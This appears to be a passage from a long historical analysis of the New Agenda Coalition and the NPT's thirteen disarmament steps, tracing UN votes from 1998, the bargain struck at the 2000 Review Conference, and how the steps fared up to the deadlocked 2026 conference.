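| First Committee, 13 November 1998 | 97 | 19 | 32 | 4 against, 12 abstained |
| General Assembly, 4 December 1998 | 114 | 18 | 38 | 4 against, 12 abstained |
| First Committee, 9 November 1999 | 90 | 13 | 37 | 5 against, 14 abstained |

In the first committee vote, seven of the 19 votes against came from nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, India, Pakistan and Israel. China abstained. Nine more votes against came from east European countries that wanted to join NATO or the EU, among them Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic. Turkey was the only non-nuclear NATO member to vote against. The other twelve non-nuclear members abstained, as did Japan, Australia and South Korea. The lobbying evidently worked best on governments that were hoping to join NATO or the EU.

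But no umbrella state voted in favour. NATO members traditionally opposed resolutions that touched the alliance's nuclear policy, so an abstention was a snub to Washington, though one that carried little risk. The European Parliament then asked EU governments to support the resolution in the Assembly, and asked governments that opposed it to name the paragraphs they objected to. The NATO members voted the same way on 4 December as they had in November. Most of the 17 additional votes came from countries that had missed the committee vote.

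The states that had given up nuclear weapons on their soil also split over the resolution. South Africa and Belarus supported it, while Kazakhstan and Ukraine abstained. Argentina also abstained, although its delegate came closer than anyone else in the debate to using renunciation as an argument for disarmament. She said the countries that had destroyed nuclear weapons or moved them off their territory had "showed the way". But she could not accept the term "nuclear-weapons capable", because it might create problems for countries that had acquired the technical capacity and then "wisely opted to limit themselves". Ireland's delegate, who introduced the resolution for the coalition, did not mention South Africa's bombs.

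### The objections and the replies

The American ambassador, Robert Grey, told the committee that the resolution challenged deterrence, which he said had kept the peace for half a century and was still the basis of defence for the United States and its allies. He argued that disarmament could proceed only as security improved, and that "no one will make nuclear disarmament occur faster" by calling deterrence illegitimate. Demanding a new commitment first, he said, would give governments an excuse for delay. France also defended deterrence and, according to Disarmament Diplomacy, called the text "nefarious". Britain said it had considered some of the proposed steps in its recent defence review and found them incompatible with a credible minimum deterrent. China liked the aim but thought it premature to ask the same measures of all five nuclear-weapon states when their arsenals differed so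 much in size.

Mexico gave the bluntest answer. Green reports that its delegate told Britain the resolution was not meant to be compatible with deterrence, and that deterrence was outmoded and inconsistent with the NPT and "must go". This was honest but poor tactics for a group seeking votes from NATO members. The European Parliament was about to assure its members that the resolution did not contradict existing NATO policy. Grey seized on the remark, telling the committee that one of the original sponsors "could not have been clearer".

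The nuclear powers and several of their allies also complained that the resolution failed to condemn the Indian and Pakistani tests. This objection is weaker, because the committee had deplored those tests in a separate resolution the day before. New Zealand had co-sponsored that resolution, and Ireland, Mexico and Brazil had spoken in favour of it. India voted against the coalition's text and told the committee that the nuclear-weapon states were using the tests as an excuse.

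Critics also complained that the world had already agreed on an agenda in 1995 and that another would distract from it. Britain said the next item on that agenda was a treaty to stop producing material for nuclear weapons, on which talks had just begun in Geneva. Grey called the coalition's list a mix of old proposals, some of which Washington had already considered and rejected. Salander granted that "there is nothing really new" in the list, but replied that the agreed agenda "does not work". This soon became hard to dispute, as the US Senate voted down the test-ban treaty on 13 October 1999 and the Geneva conference was deadlocked by early 2000.

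The coalition had a much weaker answer to the argument for deterrence. If a government believes that nuclear weapons keep it safe, reminding it of its legal duty to disarm does not make it feel safer without them. The coalition's best reply was the interim steps. Taking missiles off alert, for example, reduces the danger of an accident even if deterrence works, but Washington had already rejected that step.

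### The Middle Powers Initiative

The coalition had help from the Middle Powers Initiative, a network of citizens' organisations. Douglas Roche, a Canadian senator and former disarmament ambassador, launched the network in March 1998 to get middle-ranking governments to press the nuclear powers to disarm. The network did not know at first that eight such governments were already planning to do so. In July, Roche took a delegation to Dublin and Stockholm, and the network offered its help.

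It mostly lobbied the umbrella states. Its delegations met the Canadian prime minister and the Canadian and German foreign ministers, and went to the Netherlands, Japan and Australia. It helped to commission an Australian opinion poll in which 92 per cent of respondents wanted their government to help negotiate a ban on nuclear weapons. The foreign minister received the result the day before the vote. Australia abstained, calling the coalition's path "not practical or realistic", although an Australian commission had supplied one of the coalition's main arguments two years earlier.

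Of the states that did not vote yes, Canada came closest to doing so. Green and Disarmament Diplomacy both report that it would have voted yes if one other NATO member had joined it. None would, so Canada and Germany agreed to abstain together, which Green thinks probably led other allies to abstain too. Most NATO members had at first expected to vote no.

It is difficult to say how much of this was the network's doing. Green chaired its strategic planning committee and Ware took part in its delegations, so neither is a neutral witness, though Ware gives much of the credit to Canada. Germany had also just elected a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens, who had called for changes in nuclear policy while in opposition. The campaigners probably made it easier for sympathetic ministers to overrule cautious officials, but could not have succeeded without those ministers.

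Some of those ministers went a little further after the vote. Joschka Fischer, the German foreign minister, suggested in November that NATO drop its policy of possible first use. The alliance agreed at its Washington summit in April 1999 to consider options for arms control and disarmament, and Canada's foreign minister presented this agreement as a review of nuclear policy. Green credits the split vote for this. Five years later, Ware found that the review had made little progress.

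### The second attempt

The foreign ministers of the coalition's seven remaining members met in New York in September 1999. In their communiqué (New Agenda Coalition, 1999), they asked the five nuclear-weapon states for an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals completely, and announced a second resolution. More than sixty states co-sponsored the resolution.

The committee vote on 9 November was 90 to 13, with 37 abstentions. Green attributes the fall in support to absences, including those of some sponsors. Opposition also fell. Turkey and the Czech Republic moved from voting against to abstaining, so 14 of NATO's 16 non-nuclear members abstained. The other two, Poland and Hungary, which had joined NATO with the Czech Republic that spring, still voted no.

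The four nuclear-weapon states that had opposed the first resolution also opposed this one, and China abstained again. France accused the coalition of ulterior motives. The United States replied that it had already given a "solemn undertaking" in Article VI, and asked why it should give any more. Canada praised the resolution but abstained again, saying that the nuclear-weapon states and their allies "need to be engaged" if its goals were to be met. The coalition could keep winning majorities in the General Assembly without these states, but it would need their consent at the NPT Review Conference in spring 2000.

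## The bargain struck at the 2000 Review Conference

Expectations were low when the NPT's sixth Review Conference opened in New York on 24 April 2000. The three preparatory meetings had produced no recommendations. Russia and China were angry about American plans for a national missile defence, which would breach the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 unless Russia agreed to amend it. Yet within four weeks the five nuclear-weapon states had promised to eliminate their arsenals and accepted thirteen practical steps towards doing so.

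The fullest account is by Rebecca Johnson, head of the Acronym Institute, who attended throughout (Johnson 2000, in *The 2000 NPT Review Conference*). Norman Wulf, who led the US delegation, gave his own account six months later in *Observations From the 2000 NPT Review Conference* (Arms Control Association, 2000). Johnson's institute supplied some of the ideas behind the steps, and Wulf was defending his government's record, so neither is neutral, but they agree on most of what happened.

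### The committee on practical steps

In 1998 South Africa proposed a special body to spell out the "systematic and progressive efforts" on disarmament that the nuclear powers had promised in 1995. The United States thought a separate body would give disarmament too much weight in the review. According to Wulf, it relented once the mandate covered all of Article VI, which binds every member, and Ambassador Clive Pearson of New Zealand emerged as chairman. Abdallah Baali, the Algerian president of the conference, secured agreement on this arrangement just before the conference opened.

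Pearson's country, New Zealand, was one of the seven members of the New Agenda Coalition, so a coalition diplomat was now drafting the text. Wulf took the Non-Aligned Movement's acceptance of Pearson as a sign that the movement would let the coalition's proposals replace its own more radical ones.

Mexico's foreign minister, Rosario Green, introduced those proposals on the first day. Johnson and Rissanen (2000) report in *The Review Conference Opens* that the coalition again asked the five for an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, and wanted them "to engage in an accelerated process of negotiations" between 2000 and 2005. Green also repeated the interim steps of the 1998 declaration, including no first use among the five, and asked them to separate warheads from missiles. According to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 2nd meeting* (2000), Ireland's foreign minister,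 Brian Cowen, based the case on the treaty's "underlying bargain". Green's statement for the seven, as summarized in the same record, does not mention South Africa's dismantled bombs.

The five nuclear powers replied on 1 May with a joint statement that France had spent months coordinating. They declared an "unequivocal commitment" to the "ultimate goals" of eliminating nuclear weapons and of general and complete disarmament. They took the word "unequivocal" from the coalition, which Rauf (2000), in *An Unequivocal Success?*, calls a "deft move". The coalition and the Non-Aligned Movement answered the next day that elimination was "an obligation and a priority and not an ultimate goal".

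The statement helped the conference more by setting aside the dispute over missile defence. The five agreed to preserve and "strengthen" the ABM Treaty, a pledge that Washington and Moscow could each interpret as they liked. They also accepted a Chinese condition on the proposed ban on producing fissile material, the plutonium and enriched uranium used in bombs. Talks had to wait until the Conference on Disarmament, the permanent negotiating forum in Geneva, agreed on a full programme of work. China wanted that programme to cover weapons in space, and the United States refused.

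Pearson's group met between 3 and 10 May. The nuclear-weapon states objected to much of his first draft. After he revised it, Japan, Australia and five NATO members (Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Norway) complained that he had moved too far towards the nuclear powers. His final version, dated 11 May, had 17 points and kept the sentence on accelerated negotiations. It also referred four times to "strategic stability", at Russia's insistence. The phrase usually means a balance in which neither side could gain by striking first. The coalition disliked it because some nuclear powers took it to require keeping nuclear weapons.

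The third week ended in deadlock. The United Nations' *Report of Main Committee I* (2000) records that the main disarmament committee agreed only that Pearson's paper "provides a framework for further work".

### The five and the seven

On Saturday 13 May the five nuclear-weapon states and the seven coalition members met privately for the first time. Wulf writes that the United States suggested the meeting. Johnson also understood this to be so, though she notes some dispute about who approached whom, and Rauf traces the idea to a lunch given by Canada. Both sides asked Steffen Kongstad of Norway to moderate, which according to Rauf meant little more than chairing and calling on speakers. The two groups began with the review of the previous five years, to find out whether they could work together, and then took up Pearson's draft.

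Baali tried a larger group on the Monday, inviting about thirty "representative countries". A few of the European delegates he had left out got in by sitting with non-aligned delegations. Attendance grew to about 45 delegations, the talks went nowhere, and Baali turned back to the twelve. By Wednesday 17 May they had settled most of the text, but four points remained:

- **The undertaking to eliminate nuclear weapons.** Britain, China and the United States would accept it, but France and Russia would not.
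- **Tactical (short-range) weapons.** Russia would discuss them only in the context of strategic stability.
- **Transparency.** China wanted to delete the demand for more information about arsenals, or match it with a promise of no first use.
- **Involving all five in disarmament.** France disliked this, having already made cuts of its own.

That evening Baali made the twelve show their draft to the other delegations. He then sent them back into private talks and warned them that they would have to explain themselves to the conference if they failed. The talks broke up after 1.30 in the morning without agreement. In *Strategic Blockade*, a briefing written during the deadlock, Johnson (2000) identifies Russia as the main obstacle.

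On Thursday morning Antonio de Icaza, the Mexican ambassador who spoke for the coalition, described its concessions to more than fifty delegations. He said that the seven had entered the talks at the nuclear powers' request, that he did not much like the draft himself, and that they could concede no more. Russia's ambassador, Yuri Kapralov, then accepted the draft "in the spirit of compromise". France accepted it next, but said it would still have preferred a commitment to an "ultimate goal". China held out for another day. Rauf dates Russia's change of position to 17 May, but a campaigner said at a press briefing on 19 May that Russia and France had agreed the day before, which supports Johnson's date (United Nations (2000)).

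Johnson adds that Russia gave up more than it needed to. On Wednesday night the coalition and the other nuclear powers had agreed to mention strategic stability in the introduction to the most important group of steps. But someone typed up the wrong version, which lacked the phrase, and Russia accepted it. Her briefing from that night does quote the introduction with "strategic stability" in it, while the adopted text has only "international stability".

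The conference then almost failed over a paragraph about Iraq's compliance with the treaty. Baali stopped the clock shortly before midnight on Friday 19 May to keep the final day from ending, and the delegates finished on Saturday evening. During the night, some delegates asked whether the five would issue the disarmament steps as their own statement if the rest of the agreement fell through. France, Russia and China refused, because they had accepted the steps only as part of a larger deal.

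### What the coalition gave up

Pearson's draft of 11 May was already milder than the coalition's opening position because it left out a promise of no first use. The private talks weakened it further, as the final text in the Acronym Institute's *NPT Review Conference 2000, Final Document (excerpts)* shows.

| Subject | Pearson's draft, 11 May | Adopted text, 20 May |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | An unequivocal undertaking, with accelerated negotiations in 2000–2005 | An unequivocal undertaking, with no dates or accelerated negotiations |
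| Tactical weapons | Reductions leading to total elimination | Further reductions, "based on unilateral initiatives" |
| Alert status | Take weapons off alert and remove warheads from missiles | "Concrete agreed measures" to reduce operational status |
| Transparency | More information on arsenals and stocks of fissile material | More information on capabilities, as a "voluntary" measure |
| Role of all five | Join the process "at an early and appropriate stage" | Join "as soon as appropriate" |
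| Reports on Article VI | Annual | Regular |

The most serious loss was the phrase "accelerated process of negotiations". Had it stayed in the text, delegates in 2005 could simply have asked whether such negotiations had taken place. Without it, the new promise had the same weakness as Article VI. Rauf reports that Britain objected to the 2000–2005 time frame. In July 2000 the Acronym Institute granted that the lack of a timetable might be a weakness, but thought the politics of the conference had made one unattainable.

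One target date survived in the text, which urges the Conference on Disarmament to adopt a programme of work that includes talks on fissile material, with the aim of finishing them within five years. Graham (2000), in *Surviving the Storm*, presents this as an obligation with a timetable. That overstates the commitment, because the talks could not start until China and the United States settled their dispute about space.

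The coalition also made one gain in the private talks. The adopted steps mention strategic stability only once, in connection with the ABM Treaty, so Russia could no longer cite the phrase as a condition for cutting its tactical weapons.

### The thirteen steps

In brief, the members agreed on:

1. early entry into force of the test-ban treaty
2. a moratorium on nuclear tests until then
3. negotiations on a ban on producing fissile material for weapons
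4. a body to deal with nuclear disarmament in the Conference on Disarmament
5. irreversibility in nuclear disarmament and arms control
6. an unequivocal undertaking by the five to eliminate their arsenals
7. entry into force of START II, the 1993 US–Russian treaty on long-range weapons, a further treaty (START III), and preservation of the ABM Treaty
8. completion of the Trilateral Initiative, a verification project of the United States, Russia and the IAEA
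9. six measures by all five nuclear-weapon states
10. international verification of fissile material that their militaries no longer need
11. a reaffirmation that general and complete disarmament is the ultimate objective
12. regular reports by all members on how they are carrying out Article VI
13. better means of verifying disarmament

Step 9 contains most of the coalition's interim measures. It calls on the five to make further unilateral cuts, disclose more about their forces, reduce tactical weapons, lower the readiness of their weapons, rely less on them in security policy, and all join the disarmament process. Wulf counts these separately, which makes 18 measures in all. The introduction to step 9 requires the measures listed there to promote "international stability" and to follow "the principle of undiminished security for all". A government that believes its security depends on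 nuclear weapons could use either phrase to postpone almost anything on the list.

Step 5 was a new and practical rule that disarmament should be irreversible. Johnson explains that some nuclear powers were recycling plutonium and other components from dismantled warheads, which they could use to make new ones. Under the rule, a state could not count a warhead as eliminated while keeping its parts for another.

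Step 7 tied the ABM Treaty, a bilateral agreement, to the NPT. Graham, who had led the American delegation in 1995, argued that withdrawing from it would now go against an NPT-related commitment. Step 12 gave the other members a way to follow up, because a government that has to report regularly on disarmament must show some progress or explain why there is none.

### The unequivocal undertaking

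The United States gave the new undertaking six months after asking at the UN why it should promise anything beyond Article VI. The undertaking commits the nuclear-weapon states "to accomplish the total elimination of their nuclear arsenals". The five states thereby committed themselves to the result that the World Court had read into Article VI in 1996.

Graham stresses that the new sentence neither calls elimination an "ultimate" goal nor links it to general and complete disarmament. Earlier promises had done both. The word "ultimate" allowed the nuclear powers to put elimination off indefinitely, and the link let a government say it would give up its nuclear weapons once the world had given up its armies. General disarmament now has a separate step. France was unhappy about this because the Court had separated the two in the same way.

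The separation is less clear than Graham suggests. The sentence ends by referring to nuclear disarmament, "to which all States Parties are committed under Article VI", and Article VI mentions both nuclear disarmament and general and complete disarmament. Rauf reports that the nuclear powers therefore considered the two still linked, and that France described the undertaking as subject to the article's "checks and balances".

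Its legal force was also open to dispute. A final document does not amend the treaty, although lawyers can use a later agreement among a treaty's parties as evidence of what the treaty means. Graham called the steps "NPT-related obligations". Wulf called them a "political commitment" by the nuclear-weapon states to make their best efforts. De Icaza said at the close that "what has always been implicit has now become explicit", a remark Wulf quotes with approval. This description suited both sides. The coalition could say that the five had finally admitted their duty, and the United States could say that its policy had not changed, which is more or less what an unnamed American official told the *New York Times*. Britain's defence secretary, Geoff Hoon, pointed out on television that there was "no specific timetable".

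The undertaking's effect was mostly political. The five nuclear powers had now said, in a text that every delegation accepted, that their possession of nuclear weapons was temporary. If one of them later described its arsenal as permanent, other members could quote the text to show that it was contradicting its own promise.

### The allies' anger

When the twelve showed their draft to the conference on 17 May, Germany and Japan were hostile. Belgium's ambassador, Jean Lint, complained that all the other members risked being held hostage if the twelve failed. Most of the nuclear powers' allies had dutifully abstained on the coalition's UN resolutions, and now the nuclear powers were negotiating with the coalition without them.

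The five NATO allies also objected to the text, because they had wanted target dates for the test ban and the fissile material treaty and had proposed more than the coalition on transparency and tactical weapons. Johnson replied in her briefing that this missed the point, since the nuclear powers' joint statement of 1 May had made the passages on fissile material and the ABM Treaty almost impossible to change. Wulf writes that the allies could not know how much their proposals had influenced the private talks, and that there would have been no agreed document without those talks.

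Johnson thinks Washington chose the seven because they were more pragmatic than the Non-Aligned Movement and more determined than the allies. Their determination probably mattered most. Germany and Japan depended on American protection and were unlikely to block a text that Washington supported, so Washington had less need to bargain with them than with Mexico or Egypt, which might well have blocked it.

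### Why the five agreed

The nuclear powers feared a failed conference because a breakdown at the first review since the treaty became permanent would have supported India's and Pakistan's argument that the treaty was a discriminatory relic. According to *The 2000 NPT Review Conference and Nuclear Disarmament* (2001), the non-nuclear states found after 1995 that they were losing their leverage. They still had a little, because any of them could block a final document. Threatening to do so was more believable than threatening to let the treaty lapse, since three of the five earlier reviews had ended without a document and the treaty had survived. But the threat expired when the conference closed, so the coalition could use it to obtain promises, not to enforce them.

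The coalition was well placed to use this leverage because its members came from several blocs and it had already won two large votes at the UN. It was also asking for something Washington could accept. Wulf notes that the United States had argued for years that disarmament would come in small steps rather than through a single treaty, and that most of the coalition's proposals were of this kind.

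There is little evidence that the coalition succeeded because members had given up nuclear weapons or the option of them. Johnson, Wulf and Rauf all explain its success in detail, and none of them mentions this history. Wulf brings up South Africa, Brazil and four other states only as examples for countries still outside the treaty. The draft review of 11 May included thanks to Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine for removing the weapons on their territory, but none of the three joined the private talks. Ireland, which had no weapons programme to give up, took part in those talks on the same terms as South Africa.

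South Africa did contribute a great deal, including the original proposal for Pearson's committee. It was less successful in holding the nuclear powers to what they had said. It circulated statements from the test-ban negotiations in which four of them had indicated that they would not use other technologies to develop new types of weapon. The four accused it of quoting them out of context and rejected the paragraph it wanted.

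Rivalry between Russia and the United States also helped the coalition. Russia's parliament had approved START II and the test-ban treaty just before the conference, partly to embarrass the United States, whose Senate had rejected the test ban. The Americans arrived on the defensive. They could be flexible after the statement of 1 May took missile defence off the agenda, and by 17 May most of the pressure was on Russia. Russia had come to New York for praise and did not want to be blamed for a failure. Baali deserves some credit, because the threat of blame worked only after he made the twelve argue in front of everyone else.

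British mediation probably affected the wording more than the outcome. Of the nuclear powers, Britain began closest to the coalition's position, and Johnson credits it with drawing the others towards a compromise. She describes the sentence on elimination that they finally accepted as a US–British formulation. Britain had also opposed the dates, so its help required concessions.

The five could also agree because the steps committed them to very little by any set date. Wulf admits that the United States had wanted a consensus document but had not expected one. Johnson reports speculation that the United States would not have minded losing the disarmament steps if Iraq could be blamed. Wulf denies that his government accepted the steps out of expediency, and senior American officials did intervene to settle the wording on Iraq, which supports his denial. But by November 2000 he already thought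 progress on all 18 measures by 2005 was "highly unlikely".

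## What became of the thirteen steps, 2001 to 2026

The thirteen steps are a good test of whether moral pressure binds the nuclear powers, because all five had agreed to them by consensus and nobody could punish a government for going back on them. But the fact that a government kept a step is only weak evidence that the pressure worked if it would have done so anyway.

### Missile defence and the arms treaties

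The step on strategic arms treaties failed first. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, which it had promised 19 months earlier to preserve and strengthen. Bush argued that a treaty made with the Soviet Union was stopping the country from defending itself against missiles from smaller hostile states. Either party could lawfully leave at six months' notice, so other NPT members could only object. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. The next day Russia declared that START II no longer bound it, and the two countries never concluded START III. The Trilateral Initiative also ended that year, with its verification methods unused.

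Bush did want fewer nuclear weapons. In a campaign speech quoted in *NPT 2000* (Johnson, 2000), he proposed cutting the arsenal to the "lowest possible number" consistent with national security and taking as many weapons as possible off high alert. He argued that the country should not keep weapons its military planners did not need, and he wanted to avoid "years and years of detailed arms control negotiations".

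The Moscow Treaty of May 2002 reflected this approach. It limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2012, but it had no inspections of its own. It also let both sides store the warheads they removed, which was hard to reconcile with the step on irreversibility. New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in April 2010, was much closer to what the coalition had asked for. It lowered the limit to 1,550 and provided for inspections and data exchanges.

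Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to respect the limits for another year, but the United States did not take up the offer. According to BASIC, a British security think tank, American officials described the expiry as the end of unilateral US restraint and argued that a bilateral framework no longer fitted strategic realities. The two largest nuclear arsenals now have no agreed limits for the first time since 1972.

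### How many warheads are left

The nuclear powers' best evidence of progress is the number of warheads, which has fallen by about two thirds. According to Johnson, delegates in 2000 cited the UN Secretary-General's estimate of more than 35,000 warheads. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,187 in January 2026. About 9,745 of those were in military stockpiles for potential use, including 4,012 deployed on missiles and aircraft. The rest were retired American and Russian warheads awaiting dismantling. The two estimates come from different sources, so the comparison is rough.

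Most of this fall probably had little to do with the thirteen steps. The United States and the Soviet Union decided in 1991 to withdraw most of their short-range weapons, and START I, signed the same year, required deep cuts in long-range ones, so many of the warheads in the 2000 estimate were already surplus. The cuts Bush made as president followed the reasoning of his campaign speech.

The steps more plausibly contributed to British and French cuts. Britain announced in 2006 that it would reduce its operational warheads from fewer than 200 to fewer than 160, and presented this as part of its disarmament record under the NPT. France announced in 2008 that it would go below 300 warheads. Both cuts were the kind of unilateral reduction that step 9 called for, but together they came to a few hundred warheads at most, out of a worldwide fall of about 23,000. In 2021, Britain reversed course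 and raised the ceiling on its stockpile from 225 to 260.

New START is harder to classify. Obama signed it less than a month before the 2010 Review Conference, so the NPT may well have given him a reason to hurry. But the treaty limited deployed long-range warheads and did not limit those in storage.

The total number of warheads is still falling, but Kristensen and Korda attribute this entirely to the dismantling of retired warheads, and the pace of dismantling is slowing. The number available for use rose by about 130 in the year to January 2026, partly because they revised their estimate for Russia. China's arsenal grew from about 600 to 620. Kristensen and Korda expect that the world may soon add new warheads faster than it dismantles old ones.

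### Tests and bomb material

The moratorium on nuclear tests has the best record of the thirteen steps. None of the five has openly conducted a nuclear explosion since 2000, though the United States alleges that China carried out a secret test in 2020, which China denies. All five had already stopped testing by 1996, and American weapons laboratories see no technical or military reason to resume, according to the Arms Control Association's *An Action Agenda for Renewing Action On the NPT's Disarmament Pillar*. The moratorium therefore required little of them. It now looks less secure because President Trump has threatened to start testing again.

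The test-ban treaty is still not in force. It needs ratification by 44 named states, and nine of them have not ratified it (Kimball, 2026, *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*). The United States and China signed in 1996 but never ratified. Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023. Egypt, a member of the New Agenda Coalition, is also among the nine, mainly because Israel is outside the NPT. Egypt has therefore helped for 26 years to delay the first of the steps it demanded.

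The treaty to stop producing fissile material fared even worse. The Conference on Disarmament was supposed to finish it within about five years but has never begun serious negotiations. After China relaxed its demand for parallel talks on space, the Bush administration decided in 2004 that nobody could verify such a treaty effectively. The conference finally agreed on a programme of work in 2009, but Pakistan, which was outside the NPT and had made no promise in 2000, prevented it from starting because it feared having to live with a smaller stock than India's.

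In 2000, China had also insisted on removing a call for a moratorium on production while the treaty was being negotiated. *The Bomb Wins Again* (Rauf, 2026) reports that the United States plans to produce highly enriched uranium again by 2030 and that China restarted plutonium separation in 2026. Both materials have civilian or naval uses as well as uses in weapons.

### Transparency, alert and doctrine

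Some countries kept the promise of more openness for about a decade. In 2010 the United States published the size of its stockpile. Britain had disclosed details of its arsenal in 1998, but in 2021 it announced it would no longer publish how many nuclear weapons, deployed warheads or deployed missiles it had. Kristensen and Korda find that nuclear-armed states are generally becoming more secretive, and the end of New START has removed the official data on American and Russian deployments.

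The five nuclear powers never agreed on the "concrete agreed measures" to lower the readiness of their weapons. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are still on high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian.

The step on reducing the role of nuclear weapons in security policy had some success under Obama, whose 2010 policy review narrowed the circumstances in which the United States would consider using them. Since then the trend has mostly reversed. In 2024 Russia widened the conditions under which it would use nuclear weapons, and it has been building facilities for them in Belarus. Britain plans to buy 12 American aircraft that can carry nuclear bombs, which would restore a role the Royal Air Force gave up in 1998. In August 2026, the Arms Control Association's *Digests and Blog* (2026) described changes under discussion in Washington as a "stark shift" towards preparing to fight with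 tactical nuclear weapons, though it said the changes might also help avoid a race in strategic weapons.

### The conferences from 2005 to 2022

Before the 2005 Review Conference, the Bush administration said that it no longer supported all the steps. At the conference, Egypt insisted on an agenda that treated the promises of 2000 as a standard for the review, and the administration resisted. Delegates spent more than two of their four weeks on the agenda and the organisation of work, and the conference ended without agreement on substance.

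By 2010 Obama had endorsed the goal of a world without nuclear weapons, and the Review Conference adopted a plan of 64 actions. The five nuclear powers reaffirmed the unequivocal undertaking and promised to "accelerate concrete progress" on the steps of 2000. The conference also asked them to report back in 2014. The plan set no deadline for disarmament, but it revived promises that Washington had largely abandoned. The change probably had more to do with Obama's election than with anything the coalition had done in between.

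No conference since then has agreed on a substantive document. The United States blocked the 2015 text over a proposed conference on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. Russia blocked the 2022 text because it referred to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, which Russian forces occupied.

### The 2026 Review Conference

The eleventh Review Conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. The New Agenda Coalition had only six members left, since Slovenia and later Sweden had quit. On 30 April the New Agenda Coalition (2026) asked the five nuclear-weapon states to recommit to the unequivocal undertaking, the thirteen steps and the 2010 plan. It wanted detailed plans for cutting arsenals, and suggested targets and deadlines for measuring progress. It also asked Russia and the United States to respect the New START limits until they had a new agreement.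 Several of its other requests, such as taking weapons off high alert, dated from 1998.

The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated a first draft early in the second week and then kept shortening it. The final version was eight pages long.

#### Iran

Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked Iran again from February 2026. The sites were under IAEA safeguards, the agency's system of inspections, but the agency's board had found that Iran was not complying with its obligations under them. On the conference's opening day, the American delegation objected at length to Iran becoming a vice-president, a largely ceremonial post, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026).

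The first draft noted "grave concerns" about the attacks. According to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* (2026), the United States opposed this sentence, and Viet left it out of the next version. The final draft said that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons," and the United States insisted on keeping those words. Iran would not accept a text that named it and did not mention the bombing. Viet decided not to put the document forward, so neither government had to block it in public. Rauf reports that China suggested withholding it.

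The American delegate said he had been ready to accept the final draft and accused Iran of holding the treaty's members "hostage". Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes each of the deadlocks in 2015, 2022 and 2026 to a single regional issue and concludes that review conferences should not focus on such issues. Meier (2026) thinks the argument over Iran hid deeper structural problems. On disarmament, the drafts support Meier, because they had lost most of their specific commitments before the talks on Iran failed. Even if Washington and Tehran had reached a compromise, the coalition would have won very little.

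#### What the five removed

Elbahtimy (2026), in *One Day To Go*, and Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, compare successive drafts, as does the United Nations account of the last day. The main changes were these:

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Final draft |
|---|---|---|
| US–Russian limits | Regret over the suspension of New START, and a call to keep to its limits | No mention |
| Readiness of weapons | "Lowest feasible levels of alert" and exchanges of data | Voluntary measures to reduce risk |
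| Permanent possession | A statement that extending the treaty indefinitely did not mean keeping the weapons indefinitely | No mention |
| Fissile material | Moratoriums on production, and dismantling or conversion of plants | No mention of either |
| First use | A reference to no first use | No mention |
| Reports by the five | Interactive public sessions in every review cycle | A "private plenary" in the next cycle only |

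Instead of negotiations, the final draft called for "constructive dialogue" that "could facilitate future arms control discussions".

Flatoff and Kimball write that the five "worked together to methodically eliminate" specific commitments. Rauf's account suggests a less orderly process, in which each government removed what it disliked most. Russia objected to the "total elimination" of nuclear arsenals and preferred "ultimate and complete elimination", although the coalition had fought to keep the word "ultimate" out of the undertaking in 2000. Washington regarded the New START framework as out of date. The five quarrelled openly about one another's arsenals, but each benefited from the others' deletions, so they did not need to coordinate closely.

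Kimball and Rauf disagree about how far the final draft went back on earlier promises. Kimball says it would have formally reaffirmed the decisions of 1995, 2000 and 2010. Rauf, who compared the last two versions paragraph by paragraph, says it only "recalled" them. The coalition had asked for reaffirmation "without qualification", so on Rauf's reading it did not get even its most modest request.

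#### What survived

The non-nuclear states won one argument, over the test-ban treaty. The United States tried to remove language supporting the treaty, and most other members refused. The final draft still stressed the need for nuclear-weapon states to ratify it and maintain their testing moratoriums, and it praised the network of stations that monitors for explosions. Rauf writes that a separate passage recognising a norm against testing disappeared, partly because Russia wanted it out. The day before the conference ended, the United States, Britain and France issued a statement supporting better monitoring of tests of any size. Keeping the treaty language was a useful defence of an existing promise, but the members never agreed on the draft that contained it.

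On the last afternoon, the United States proposed adopting the paragraphs on the review process as a separate decision. Japan agreed, but Russia and China objected to taking one part out of the package. According to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), Iran also blocked it. The proposal failed, so the five nuclear-weapon states avoided even the private questioning about their reports.

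Ireland then published a closing statement for the coalition. Its six members said they "would have expected to see more flexibility from the nuclear-weapon States", particularly since many non-nuclear states had shown so much. They called for "collective, constructive and bold leadership" but threatened no consequences.

### How the nuclear-weapon states defend their record

The legal defence of modernising nuclear arsenals relies on the loose wording of Article VI. The Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences' *The NPT after New York* accepts that modernisation may still be lawful under the article, but adds that many non-nuclear states see it as a breach of the treaty's spirit.

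The United States defends its record politically by saying that other states did not reciprocate. An American delegate told the 2025 preparatory meeting that China and Russia had failed for too long to match US "leadership and transparency", according to the Arms Control Association's *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting*. China replies that the states with the largest arsenals have to disarm first, and its delegate said in 2026 that it had "no interest" in the multilateral talks the United States had proposed. Britain and France cite the risk of proliferation, and Britain also cites Russia's aggression in Europe. The Russian news agency TASS (2026) reported that a State Department spokesman said after the conference that the United States remained "firmly committed" to all three pillars of the NPT, including disarmament. Rauf, however, quotes the American closing statement as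 saying, "This is called the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, not the nuclear disarmament treaty".

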